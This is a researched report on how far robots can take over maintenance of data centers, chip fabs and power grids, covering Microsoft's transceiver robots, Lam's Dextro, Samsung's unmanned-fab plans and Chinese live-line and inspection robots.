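The team aimed for robots between Levels 2 and 3, and admitted that even Levels 1 and 2 were difficult. On this scale, Meta's supervised trials belong at Level 2. Only Level 4 would let an operator stop sending people into the server halls, and even then Hong and colleagues imagined someone on site providing oversight.

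Microsoft began with the network, where failures are common and often take several attempts to fix. It built two prototypes. The first is an arm with a slim gripper that slides between optical cables, gently pushes them apart and grips the transceiver by its pull tab, without pressing on the fiber. A vision system guides the arm to the right port, where it can unplug, plug in or reseat the transceiver.

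The second prototype cleans transceivers and their cables. A technician or the first robot inserts a transceiver with its cable attached. The machine identifies the transceiver type, detaches the cable, photographs the ends of the fibers, cleans whatever fails inspection and reconnects the two parts. It inspects eight fibers in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. If it cannot confirm that a part is clean, it requests human help. The robots could carry spare transceivers and install one when cleaning fails, but the team did not include laying new fiber.

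Hong and colleagues argued strongly against using humanoids to replace failed hardware. Racks can be so tall that even a skilled person struggles to remove heavy equipment from the top. Fingers are also a poor fit, because technicians sometimes cannot reach the transceiver with a finger and pull on the cable instead. The team preferred many small machines that share parts, since each one costs less, is easier to repair and can be installed a row at a time. Their argument is about one kind of workplace, and a general-purpose robot might still be the better choice if it could use specialized grippers as tools.

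Published work since then has been modest. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hardest part of the first prototype's job, planning a path through thin, flexible cables that overlap and hide one another. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* now describes robots that also install fiber, and sets a goal of covering the hardware's whole life, from assembling racks to decommissioning them. It presents this as research and doesn't mention any robot doing repairs in a working Azure data center.

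Oleynikova worked on robotics at Google, Microsoft and Nvidia before she founded the startup Exclaim. The company plans to build mobile robots that clean optics, reconnect cables and replace drives at any height in a rack, without changes to the building. Its reported funding of $4.95 million (Oladimeji, 2026) is small for a company that has to build hardware.

Independent tests suggest why progress is slow. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tabletop model of a data center's network panel, built at the chipmaker Analog Devices. A robot had to grip and unplug a fiber connector, press its tip against a cleaning pad, and put it back in the same port to within a millimeter. People first guided the robot through about 100 demonstrations of each phase. With one camera on its wrist, the robot succeeded at both gripping and reinserting 36% of the time.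 Adding a second camera with a view of the whole scene and improving the image processing raised this to 76%.

The jump is impressive, but the researchers ran the test at its easiest setting, with every other port empty, because their two-finger gripper could not work among tightly packed cables. They also used a single-fiber connector. With 48 trials for each setup, the true success rate could be about 12 percentage points higher or lower. In a real rack, a failure might also unplug a neighboring cable, so an operator would probably want a success rate far above 76% before letting the robot work unsupervised.

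Several companies already sell a narrower kind of robot, the robotic patch panel, which switches optical fibers between ports inside a cabinet. Hong and colleagues cite Telescent and Eaton as suppliers. These panels avoid the clutter problem because their makers control everything inside the cabinet. However, they only change which machines are connected to each other and don't repair broken links.

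In an orbital data center, where no technician can visit, robots would have to do all of this work. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reviews what space robots have done so far. People on the ground have used Dextre, a robot on the outside of the International Space Station, to replace batteries and cameras, and other missions have docked with satellites to extend their lives. None of these systems has exchanged parts on its own hundreds of times a year or repaired a broken maintenance robot. Repairing the robots is a concern on Earth too. Hong and colleagues wanted to make sure that today's data center technicians would not simply become robot technicians.

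### Hardware that needs fewer hands

Operators can also remove the need for a repair by changing the equipment, and sometimes the change is trivial. One of Meta's devices is little more than a mechanical finger that presses the power button on a Mac Mini, and a remote power switch would make it unnecessary. Microsoft once had servers shut down to avoid overheating because too few staff were on site to restart the cooling units. DCD points out that the company could have designed the system to restart them automatically.

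Hong and colleagues recommend standard shapes for transceivers. The electrical contacts already follow a standard, but the end that a person grips comes in tens of designs that differ in color, shape, material and stiffness. A common pull tab would make it much easier for a robot to reseat a transceiver, but cables would still be in the way, and the old designs would remain in a large operator's data centers for years. At Level 4, designers could also stop leaving room for people, which would let them pack the hardware more densely. The operator would then have to rely on robots, because a technician might no longer be able to reach a part if the robot failed.

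In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to use a new type of dust-tolerant fiber connector from 3M in Azure data centers (Converge Digest, 2026). Ordinary connectors press the ends of two fibers together, so a speck of dust can block the light. The new ones widen the beam as it crosses the gap, so a speck blocks a smaller share of it. The companies expect this to reduce routine cleaning and inspection, which is the work Microsoft's researchers built their second robot to do. Technicians would still have to plug in the cables and replace damaged ones.

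*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a compute tray with no internal cables in Nvidia's rack of the same name. This design gives a technician fewer connectors to loosen or put back wrongly. The tray must still connect to coolant, power and the outside network, and somebody still has to lift it out. Whether the design would help Meta's robots depends on how much of the GB300's difficult cabling is inside the trays rather than between racks.

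Building connections into the rack can also make the remaining faults harder to fix. In Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that joins 72 GPUs, trays plug into a shared backplane. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors* cites a report that signal problems in this backplane caused data errors that could take hours to isolate and fix. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) also lists backplane downtime among the GB200 version's reliability problems. A robot that can swap a tray in minutes is not much help when the fault is in the backplane.

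The same trade-off appears in co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts next to the switch chip instead of in plug-in transceivers. Drew Alduino, Meta's director of optical infrastructure, told a conference, according to Converge Digest, that in Meta's tests these parts ran about five times longer between failures than comparable plug-in transceivers. Meta had logged some 15 million device-hours without an unserviceable failure. Broadcom (2025), which makes the switches, announced a million port-hours at Meta without a link flap (a connection dropping and recovering), although Meta ran that test in a laboratory.

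Co-packaged optics make repairs rarer but much bigger. ServeTheHome's *Broadcom CPO Reliability Testing with TH5-Bailly* notes that a technician can replace a plug-in module in seconds, while a bad co-packaged one can mean pulling out the whole switch and working inside it. The article gives an average of 2.5 million hours between failures for co-packaged modules, which is one failure every 25 hours across 100,000 of them. If plug-in modules fail five times as often, the same number of them would have one failure every five hours. Alduino was undecided about using the technology at scale because a single failure could disable several ports at once, and he wanted to know how much of the network would go down with them.

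Replacing a whole switch or tray might be easier for a robot than replacing a small module. The unit is heavy, but sliding it out is closer to transport than to repair because the robot handles one large object on rails rather than a tiny module among fibers. The delicate work would then happen in a workshop, where a person or a machine could open the unit on a bench. This would keep people out of the server hall but still require their skill.

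The most direct way to avoid a repair is to leave the broken part in place and switch to a spare. Inside an optical module, a few extra lasers can replace those that burn out. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) calculates how failures fall as the number of spare lasers rises, and notes that Microsoft has demonstrated a similar scheme without any link flapping. If the whole module fails, someone still has to replace or service it. At the cluster level, Lablup's operators kept three of their 63 servers as spares, and Meta reserves standby GPUs for its largest training jobs.

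Nvidia's NVL72 rack has built-in spares. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Nvidia recommends running 64 of the 72 GPUs and keeping the other eight on standby or on low-priority work. The rack also has 18 switches, though 64 GPUs need only 16. When a tray or switch fails, the others keep working, and a technician can replace the failed unit while the rack is running.

Without a technician, a rack's eight spare GPUs would last about 15 months if GPUs failed at the 9% a year that Meta once measured. At IBM's rate of 2 to 5% a month, they would last between two and six months. These are rough estimates based on the failure rates in the opening section. A fault that disabled a whole tray would use up four spares at once. Once the spares ran out, the rack would keep running because its software could spread smaller jobs over the remaining GPUs.

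More spares would extend these times, but they are expensive. Hong and colleagues consider a spare network link for every link, or a spare memory module for every GPU, impractical in both cost and energy. While technicians are available, an operator has little reason to buy more spares than it needs for the hours or days until a technician arrives.

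## Maintaining the machines in chip factories

A data center that runs out of spare servers needs new ones, and their chips are made in chip factories, or fabs. In a modern fab, machines carry the wafers almost everywhere, while people open, clean and repair the tools that process them. Since 2024, some chipmakers have also used a technician-operated robot for part of that servicing. This puts fabs slightly ahead of data centers, where repair robots are still in trials.

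### How wafers travel

Wafers move through a fab in sealed boxes, usually 25 at a time, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry the boxes from tool to tool and lower them by hoist onto a shelf at the front of each tool. Hirabara's *New Standards Initiatives Kicks Off in Japan TC Chapters* traces the full automation of this transport to the arrival of fabs for 300-millimeter wafers, the size that makers of AI chips use. Some older fabs have ceilings too low for the rails. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Increasing Roles For Robotics In Fabs*, Christian Felkel of the robot maker Kuka proposes that these fabs use wheeled robots, which Kuka sells.

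At a chipmaking tool, one robot arm puts each wafer in an airlock. After pumps remove the air, a second arm, working in a vacuum, moves the wafer into a processing chamber. The arms also need regular maintenance. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*, Pannese of the software company PDF Solutions describes a vacuum arm that makes 86,000 moves a day, or about one per second. At that rate, the arm would reach its rated life of 11 million moves in about 127 days, so fabs schedule a service every 90 days.

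TMTPost's *三星电子半导体部门设机器人团队，拟2028年开始实际部署* cites industry insiders who put automation at 90% in the front end, where chipmakers build circuits on wafers, and 80% in the back end, where they package and test the chips. The insiders don't define these percentages, which could be shares of process steps or of labor. They say people still replace parts and maintain the equipment.

### Servicing an etch chamber

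Plasma etching is a good example of the work that remains. An etch tool cuts a pattern into a wafer with plasma, a gas broken up into charged, reactive particles. The process leaves a film of polymer on the chamber walls, and the plasma also eats away at parts near the wafer. If the film flakes, it drops particles on the wafers. Technicians therefore service each chamber on a schedule, which the industry calls preventive maintenance. A typical service has seven steps:

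1. Vent the chamber. The tool flushes out the process gases, some of them toxic, and lets in nitrogen until the pressure matches the room's.
2. Open it. Technicians unbolt the lid and lift it, often with a hoist.
3. Clean it. They remove the polymer from the walls, wearing heavy breathing protection. To reach the lower part by hand, they have to take it apart.
4. Replace the worn parts, such as the ring that surrounds the wafer. Each part has to sit in exactly the right position.
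5. Reseal the chamber. Technicians check the seals and tighten the bolts to a specified torque.
6. Pump it down. Vacuum pumps remove air and moisture, and a leak test shows whether the seals hold.
7. Requalify it. The tool processes test wafers, and engineers count stray particles and measure how fast and how evenly it etches. If the results are off, technicians may have to open the chamber again.

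Errors at several of these steps can reduce a fab's output. People shed skin and hair, and *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024) notes that cleanroom suits cannot stop all of it, so a service meant to remove particles can add some. Technicians also develop slightly different habits, which makes results vary from shift to shift. *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency* (Oitzman, 2024) reports two other problems described by Lam Research, the American company that makes many of the world's etch tools. Imprecisely placed parts change the etching at the wafer's edge and cause chips there to fail. Wrongly tightened bolts can shift the chamber's temperature, which may take the tool out of production again.

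Service is also expensive because the tool processes no wafers while it is open. Pannese gives the example of a tool that processes 300 wafers an hour and values each wafer at $3,000, which he calls conservative. At that value, a full day's output is worth about $21 million. A fab would lose that much only if the tool were a bottleneck, since otherwise it could send the wafers to a similar tool and catch up later.

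### A robot that services etch tools

Lam introduced Dextro, a robot for this work, in December 2024. It is a cart with a Universal Robots UR5e arm that reaches 85 centimeters and lifts up to 5 kilograms. A technician or engineer guides the cart to a tool that is out of production, docks it and operates the arm remotely. The arm can change its gripper to suit the job. Docking fixes the arm's position relative to the chamber, so it avoids much of the searching that makes cable work in a data center hard.

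At launch, Dextro installed replaceable parts and pressed them into place, tightened the bolts that seal the vacuum, and removed polymer from the side walls without anyone having to take the lower chamber apart. These tasks cover some of the cleaning, replacing and resealing, but Lam's list does not include opening the chamber or requalifying it. Price adds changing bags of photoresist and removing stuck wafers, but Lam announced neither task, and etch tools don't use bags of photoresist.

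Lam says that its Dextro robot installs parts more than twice as accurately as a person, and that people make errors in up to 5% of bolt tightening. If that rate applied to each bolt, a technician tightening ten would get at least one wrong about 40% of the time, so Lam may be counting small deviations as errors. Shen's *Lam introduces collaborative robot to boost fab efficiency* also reports a claim of "sub-micron precision", or finer than a thousandth of a millimeter. Neither Shen nor Oitzman gives a measurement to support these numbers, and no customer has confirmed them in detail.

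The time savings are easier to judge. Russel Dover, who runs Lam's customer support business, told Oitzman that one job takes the robot up to 30 minutes, including docking, and typically takes two to four times longer by hand. He said one Dextro can service up to 100 chambers once a month. At 30 minutes per chamber, the robot would spend 50 hours a month on that job and save 50 to 150 hours of downtime across the 100 chambers.

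Lam said at launch that several advanced fabs around the world had already deployed Dextro, but did not name them. Samsung is presumably one of the customers, because the head of its memory etch team, Young Ju Kim, credited the robot with "error-free maintenance" in the announcement. Dextro first worked with only two series of Lam's etch tools. Futurum's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains* reports that the robot supported six types of Lam tool by the end of 2025. By March 2026 the number was eight, according to MarketBeat, and Lam had introduced a smaller version with ten times the computing power. Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said customers had seen higher output and, in some cases, a larger share of working chips.

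Chipmakers pay for Dextro as part of the service they buy for Lam's tools. Lam's support business, which also sells spare parts and upgrades, took in a record $7.2 billion in 2025. Lam has more than 100,000 chambers installed, so even if Dextro worked with all of them, about 1,000 robots could cover one monthly job on each. That is a tiny market compared with warehouse robots, but it suits a toolmaker like Lam because it knows the inside of its chambers and already has the customers.

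Dextro does scheduled maintenance, which makes it more relevant to AI's dependence on people than the millions of robots that move goods. But a person still has to operate it. On the scale that Microsoft's researchers proposed for data centers, it would be at Level 2, the same level as Meta's trials, although Dextro is already a commercial product.

### Why most maintenance is still manual

In April 2026 SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment, published a white paper on automating preventive maintenance. Shim's *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler* summarizes the obstacles. Toolmakers design their equipment for human hands, and each names and organizes its data differently. More than 97% of the system for supplying spare parts is also unsuited to robots, so a robot that can fit a part may need someone to fetch and unwrap the part first.

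The white paper draws on a survey of 79 representatives of Intel, Samsung, SK hynix and other companies in July and August 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry* reports that about half expected automated maintenance to take ten years to arrive. The average answer was 8.23 years, or late 2033. The respondents know the work, though some may also have wanted to show that the industry needs SEMI's help.

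SEMI argues that a lack of standards, rather than of technology, is holding robots back. It proposes common connections between robots and tools, standard packaging for parts, and tools built from modules that a robot can swap. In Japan it has set up a group to standardize how maintenance robots communicate. A second group there, described in SEMI's *Task Force Organization Form* (2025), is meant to find gaps in the safety rules for mobile ones. A session at SEMICON Korea, SEMI's trade show, described current automation of maintenance as "confined to isolated pilot projects". That seems to conflict with Lam's account of deployments in several fabs, although both descriptions might fit a few dozen robots in an industry this size.

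SEMI develops standards, so it has an interest in blaming a lack of them. Its diagnosis is probably half right. A common docking point would let one robot service tools from several makers, whereas a fab today might need a different robot for each. But Dextro relies on a human operator even on tools designed by its own maker, where a lack of standards is hardly the problem. The remaining difficulty there seems to be getting a robot to notice and handle whatever is unusual about a particular chamber.

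### When a tool breaks down

Unplanned repair is further from automation. Price's examples include wafers stuck inside a tool, damaged reticles (the expensive plates that carry a chip's pattern), and small oil leaks that can cause millions of dollars of damage if nobody catches them early. A technician has to work out what happened before choosing a fix, and the tool may contain broken pieces or hazardous residue.

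Software is taking over some of the diagnosis. Samsung has built a platform that shares live data from its fabs with equipment suppliers. Wccftech's *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union’s Leverage* explains that suppliers previously had to send technicians to examine equipment too sensitive to ship out. They can now find some faults remotely. Some of these may need only a settings change, but someone still has to enter the fab to replace a broken part.

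Chamber maintenance and tool repair are both critical gaps, because chip production in a fab without people would probably collapse within months. Transport would continue at first, and sensors would detect many faults. But Dover's schedule calls for servicing each chamber every month, and Pannese's vacuum arm would reach the end of its rated life in about four months. Chambers can run past their service dates with rising defects, so exactly when production would fail is uncertain.

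### Plans for unmanned fabs

Samsung wants to close both gaps. In March 2026 Yongho Song, who heads the AI center of Samsung's chip division, showed a video of a future fab at the developer conference of Nvidia, its partner in the project. In the video, a wheeled robot delivers parts to a tool with abnormal readings, and a waiting humanoid takes them and inspects the tool. According to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids... "Robots Inspect Equipment" [GTC 2026]* (2026), Song also said that the system cuts the time to restore production to about a third. The video shows a plan, and Song did not give results from a working fab.

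Samsung's practical steps are more modest. In September, Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, reported that the company had formed an organization to put robots in its fabs, probably starting with preventive maintenance. In November, 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*, described a Robotics Team in the chip division, which may be the same group. The team plans to choose outside partners by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and start using robots in fabs in 2028. It wants to minimize the remaining manual work in equipment maintenance, parts supply and building upkeep.

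Wccftech reports that Samsung aims for complete automation by 2030. That would leave about two years between the first robots from this program and a fab that needs no workers. Samsung representatives took part in the survey whose average answer was 2033 for preventive maintenance alone, so the 2030 date is best read as an ambition. Samsung has also announced a plan to make all its factories "AI-driven" by 2030, using robots that include humanoids, but working on a phone assembly line is much easier for a humanoid than working on an etch tool.

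Mark da Silva, who directs SEMI's work on smart manufacturing, doubts that fabs will ever run without people. In Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Takes Aim At Chip Industry Workforce Training*, he says that "you're always going to need some humans in the loop", partly to build and program the robots. That reason would no longer apply if robots could build and program other robots. His stronger objection is that Intel, Samsung and TSMC are adopting robots and AI first, while many companies make older types of chips on equipment that may not support these technologies. AI servers need some of those older chips too, for example to control power, so an unmanned fab for advanced processors would not be enough to supply them without human labor.

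### Undocumented know-how

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether restarting the fabs would take decades, and the answer depends on how much of this work people know only from experience. The SEMI survey supports Lee's description of the problem. Chipmakers rely heavily on operators' experience, procedures differ between companies, and people still record a significant part of the work by hand. An AI with only the manuals and these records would lack much of what the operators know.

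Nobody has tried to restart an advanced fab with a completely new workforce, so we can't tell from the survey whether "decades" is right. Lee's scenario is also harsher than the one Cotra expects. In his, every expert disappears at once, whereas she expects AI to learn from the experts while they are still at work.

Some companies are already recording what their experts know. Tignis sells software in which experienced engineers write down the rules they use to spot trouble in a fab's data. An engineer who sees an alarm ten years later can then find out what the rule's author was looking for, even if the author has retired. Such rules capture how to diagnose a problem much better than they capture manual skill. A robot would also have to learn how hard to press a part, or when a bolt feels wrong, and it could learn this from recordings of people operating machines like Dextro. It is unknown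 whether Lam uses its robots this way.

Cotra also answers that AI could learn by trial and error, but mistakes in a fab are expensive. A poor cleaning can spoil many wafers before tests reveal the problem, and Price values a lithography scanner, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, at up to $300 million. An AI with no customers to satisfy could accept a lot of waste, but not the loss of machines it did not yet know how to build. It would have to practice on cheaper or duplicate tools first, and it would use up spare parts while it learned. Trial and error could plausibly recover the know-how for routine servicing, but it looks riskier for rare failures, which give an AI few chances to practice.

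Their remaining dispute is over how much a fab that runs itself would be worth. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested it would be hugely valuable. Lee asked whether people were the bottleneck. He thought a chipmaker would save thousands of salaries, but saw little reason for a fab to run dramatically faster without its workers. He expected that most routine tasks were already automated and that people were left to fix machines, sometimes on the night shift.

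Dextro's numbers mostly support him on speed. For each type of job, saving 30 to 90 minutes per chamber each month adds 0.07% to 0.2% to the time the chamber can work. This is worth having when a bottleneck tool produces up to $900,000 of wafers an hour, but it would raise output only slightly. Better yields could matter more, and Archer says some customers have them, though he gives no figures.

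Cotra's case for automation is instead based on the number of fabs. She argued that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, which creates pressure to build new fabs, and Collier added that the United States lacks trained people to staff them. Semiconductor Engineering cites a McKinsey forecast that, once all planned fabs are running, the United States and Europe will each be short 100,000 workers, and Asia and the Pacific more than 200,000. A shortage of workers could then limit chip production even if it hardly slows any existing fab. Wccftech adds a motive that neither debater raised, presenting Samsung's plan as a way to weaken its union after a costly dispute over bonuses. Beyond saving salaries, automation benefits a fab's owner if it lets the fab run through a strike.

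Lee agreed that more fabs would be profitable and that companies would push to automate the valuable tasks. He was unsure whether new American fabs lack workers or expertise that Taiwanese specialists find hard to write down. If expertise is scarcer, the most profitable product might be software that guides an inexperienced technician through a repair. Chipmakers could then open more fabs with less experienced staff, but they would still need people inside them.

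## Repairing power lines and substations

The grid that supplies fabs and data centers is mostly outdoors and spreads over whole countries, while the fabs and data centers themselves stand in buildings with level floors. The grid can also kill anyone who touches the wrong part. That danger gives utilities a reason to buy robots, one that most factory owners don't have. The largest utility, the State Grid Corporation of China, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026. Most of them would only inspect equipment, but the plan allocates the most money to robots that would work on live wires.

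### What line and substation crews do

Transmission lines carry power at high voltage from power plants to substations, where transformers lower the voltage. Distribution lines then carry the power to customers. The largest data centers usually connect to the transmission network through their own substations, while homes, shops and smaller sites depend on distribution lines.

Patrol is the most frequent job. Crews walk, drive or fly along a line looking for cracked insulators, frayed wire and trees that have grown too close. In a substation they read gauges, use infrared cameras to look for hot spots, and check for partial discharge, the small sparks that appear inside failing insulation.

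Switching means opening and closing switches in a fixed order, usually to isolate equipment before someone works on it. Staff do much of this remotely from control rooms, but some switches still need an operator at the cabinet. A mistake can cut power to customers or cause an arc, a burst of hot gas that can badly burn the operator.

Replacing an insulator, the string of glass, porcelain or polymer that holds a wire away from its tower, is heavier work. A crew attaches a tool that takes the weight of the wire, unpins the old string, lowers it on a rope, hoists and pins the new one, and transfers the wire's weight to it. This is scheduled maintenance if a patrol finds a crack in the string early enough, but unplanned repair if the string breaks first and drops the wire.

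Crews can do some of these jobs while the line carries current, which is called live-line work. This is more dangerous but spares customers an outage.

### Drones, cameras and robot dogs on patrol

Machines already do much of the patrolling in southern China. Guangdong Power Grid, a subsidiary of China Southern Power Grid, has more than 10,000 inspection drones that make about 500,000 flights a year, according to Li (2026), in *Guangdong power company trains robots for key tasks*. Each drone averages about one flight a week, so the fleet could probably do much more. In the city of Jiangmen, software now plans the routes, which has cut preparation for a flight from 30 minutes to one minute.

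Fixed cameras may save staff more walking than robots do. At an energy exhibition in September 2026, China Southern presented a system that connects 160,000 cameras in Shenzhen. 朱 and 李 (2026) report in *南方电网亮相2026国际数字能源展* that staff can use it to do 80% of on-site patrol tasks remotely, while AI checks the images for hazards.

Most inspection robots in substations move on wheels or tracks. They cannot reach about 30% of the points that need checking, according to *Standards Proposed for Humanoid Robots* (Tang, 2026). China's industry ministry has proposed technical standards for humanoid robots in substations, partly because robots with legs could reach those points.

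Four-legged robots may be enough for many inspection tasks. In September 2026, a driverless vehicle brought a robot dog to the electrical room of a Hangzhou convention center, where it finished 18 inspection tasks in 20 minutes. The local State Grid company described the job in *以青春为擎 守护万家灯火* (新华网, 2026). Its engineers have also sent a robot dog with an arm into a cable tunnel 19 meters underground, and a six-legged robot into the narrow cavities of substation equipment to look for cracks. The dog's hardest task was apparently getting back into its vehicle by itself, which worked only after about ten thousand failed attempts.

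Humanoids and robot dogs at one China Southern branch in Guangzhou have replaced over 80% of repetitive manual patrols and identify faults with more than 90% accuracy, according to company figures that 林 reported in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远* (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At 90% accuracy, people still have to review the alarms, and a missed fault in a substation can be expensive.

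### One job on a live 10-kilovolt line

The standard voltage of Chinese distribution lines is ten kilovolts. Crews often connect a branch line for a new customer while the main line stays on, which requires joining three branch wires to three live ones. The robot that helps them is usually a pair of insulated arms on a truck's lifting boom, with an operator on the ground.

| Step | Crew without a robot | Crew with a robot |
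|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Check the weather, confirm that the branch is not drawing power, and have the control room turn off automatic restarting after a fault | The crew does the same checks |
| Set up | Park and ground the truck, test the insulated gear, ride up in a bucket | The crew parks the truck, loads the tools and raises the robot |
| Shield | Cover the nearby wires with insulating sleeves | Less shielding is needed, since nobody is within reach of the wires |
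| Locate | Find the connection point by eye | The robot scans the wires with lasers and cameras, and the operator confirms the points on a tablet |
| Strip | Peel a short length of insulation off the live wire | The robot does this |
| Connect | Hold the branch wire in place, fit a clamp and tighten it | The robot does this |
| Finish | Repeat for the other two wires, remove the shielding and come down | The robot makes the other joints, and the crew lowers it and checks the work |

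The robot takes over the steps that put a person next to a live wire. This makes the job much safer, but a crew still has to drive out, judge the site and set everything up, so the utility would need people at every job even if the robot worked perfectly.

Utilities such as Guangdong Power Grid use such robots, and Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) describes one working on a 10-kilovolt line in November with millimeter-level accuracy. 亿嘉和 (2026), a robot maker known in English as Yijiahe, told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that its robot sales to the power sector rose 45% in 2025 to 256 million yuan, about $36 million. The company attributed the increase mainly to robots that operate equipment rather than inspect it.

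The main difficulty is that work sites vary. Wires may hang at different angles from one pole to the next, and old poles carry hardware from several decades. In September 2026, Yijiahe and Huawei's cloud business introduced a new live-line robot, the Z200Pro. 东方财富网's *亿嘉和与华为云联合发布配网带电作业机器人Z200Pro* (2026) reports Yijiahe's claim that earlier robots worked by themselves in known settings, while this one can perceive and decide in complex, unfamiliar ones. A product launch is weak evidence that the robot can do this in daily use, but if it can, that would remove one of the main reasons for having an expert watch every step.

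Connecting a branch is also a favorable case for a robot because the crew chooses the day, the line is intact, and everyone knows beforehand what the finished joint should look like. Of the four kinds of work, it is closest to scheduled maintenance. A robot that does it well has shown skill in manipulation, but it has not had to diagnose a fault.

### State Grid's plan for 8,500 robots

State Grid runs the grid in 26 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions. The Chinese outlet Jiemian made the company's robot plan public in April 2026, after seeing an internal company document. According to Li's English-language report, *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, State Grid planned to spend about 6.8 billion yuan that year, with 5.8 billion for robots and 1 billion for research and training.

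That total is roughly $1 billion, the figure Yang gives in *China plans to invest billions on a robot army to run its power grid*. Jiemian's English article converts it to $9.4 billion, ten times too high, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point.

| Type of robot | Units | Budget (yuan) | Budget per robot (yuan) | Share of equipment budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, for inspection | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | 26% |
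| Two-armed | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | 31% |
| Humanoid, for live-line work | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | 43% |

Most of the robots in this plan are for inspection, but the largest share of the money would go to humanoids, which make up only 6% of the robots. Each humanoid would cost about $700,000, some 35 times as much as 1X's NEO home robot. That price presumably includes insulation and lifting equipment.

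The share of the plan that goes to inspection depends on what the two-armed robots are for. Jiemian says they are made for handling equipment and responding to faults, while Yicai calls them inspection robots (林, 2026, *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操*). Inspection accounts for 94% of the robots and 57% of the equipment money if Yicai is right, but only 59% of the robots and 26% of the money if Jiemian is. Both could be partly right, because a robot that patrols a substation might also have arms to open a cabinet or press a reset button.

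Industry executives told Jiemian that a human inspector costs about 300,000 yuan a year, and that robots priced at around 1 million yuan would become worth buying at 600,000 to 700,000. The robot dogs in the plan are well below that price. At 300,000 yuan, one would pay for itself in a year if it replaced a single inspector and needed no supervision or repair. Official estimates of the savings from each robot are higher, at 500,000 to 800,000 yuan a year. A robot would have to replace about two inspectors to save that much, unless the estimates also count the damage and outages it prevents.

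State Grid's targets look too ambitious for this number of robots. It wants robot "penetration" in key regions to reach 30% in 2026 and more than 80% in 2027, but it hasn't clearly defined the term in public. China has roughly 100,000 substations, so 5,000 robot dogs would be enough for only 5% of them at one each, even if none went to power lines. State Grid also rolled out an earlier purchase more slowly. In 2023 it signed a 1-billion-yuan agreement with the robot maker Deep Robotics that covered more than 1,000 substations, and by 2025 there had been more than 600 deployment projects.

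There is little evidence that State Grid has carried out the plan. It intended to place pilot orders in the first quarter, make its large purchases in the third and add more in the fourth. An executive at Xianheng International, a supplier, told Jiemian that orders from state-owned companies had begun to arrive in the first quarter. But as of late June, the largest publicly disclosed Chinese purchase of such robots that year did not involve State Grid. *超2亿机器人大单，银河通用拿下* (许, 2026) describes it as a 236-million-yuan bid to supply an energy services company in the city of Yibin with robots and related equipment, including 30 robotic retail kiosks.

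That ranking doesn't prove that State Grid had bought little. Its main purchases were not due until the summer, and provincial subsidiaries might split them into smaller contracts. But on November 3, Yicai still described the 8,500 robots as a planned purchase and gave no count of deliveries. Until such a count appears, the plan is good evidence of what State Grid wants, but much weaker evidence that robots are doing this work on its grid.

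### China Southern's contest

China Southern, which runs the grid in the remaining five southern regions, tested what robot makers can do now. Its contest in autumn 2026 attracted 93 teams from 140 organizations. 新华网's *南方电网电力具身智能大赛复赛开赛* (2026) lists 64 robot makers among the entrants, along with 18 universities and research institutes. After a round in simulation, 15 teams brought their robots to a training base in the city of Dongguan to attempt three tasks:

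- inspecting substation equipment;
- shutting off power at a substation in an emergency;
- testing for voltage before someone replaces a business customer's electricity meter.

According to 朱 (2026), in *2026年电力具身智能应用大赛复赛在东莞开赛*, the competition rules required an AI model to produce the robot's movements directly and the robot to finish the whole chain of steps without help. Liang Shouyu, who heads China Southern's AI research center, told Yicai that the reason for such rules is that many robots on the market perform movements engineers programmed in advance, which makes for a good show but does not prepare a robot for a working substation.

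Many of the teams failed at cabinet doors, 林 reported in *机器人投入电力现场* (2026). The article attributes this more to poor decision-making over long tasks than to weak hands. According to Liang, a robot doing a full switching job has to plan its route, reach the right spot, open the cabinet, follow the operating rules, throw the switch, press the buttons, close and record the job, and return. If a robot completed each of those eight steps 95% of the time, it would finish the whole job only 66% of the time. At 99% per step, it would still fail about one job in 13.

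Testing for voltage was also hard because the robot had to choose the voltage tester from several tools, then touch its tip to a small contact point. It had to grasp, align and press the tester accurately, because a slip near live equipment can cause a short circuit. Competitors told Yicai that real sites were much harder than their laboratories, where the floor always has the same grip and the equipment is exactly where they expect it.

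The three tasks were more limited than a repair crew's work. The first was inspection, the second was switching, and the third was one step of a maintenance job, after which someone else would still have to replace the meter. None involved a broken part or an overhead line. A strong result would have supported using robots for routine substation work, but it would have been little evidence that they could do repairs.

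Six teams were to go on to a final in Guangzhou on November 5 and 6. Yicai's article on the second day did not name a winner or give any team's success rate. It reported that people in the industry thought wide use was still several years away and that success at key actions would have to approach 100% first. They said grid robots were in small trials, with larger pilots and common standards still to come.

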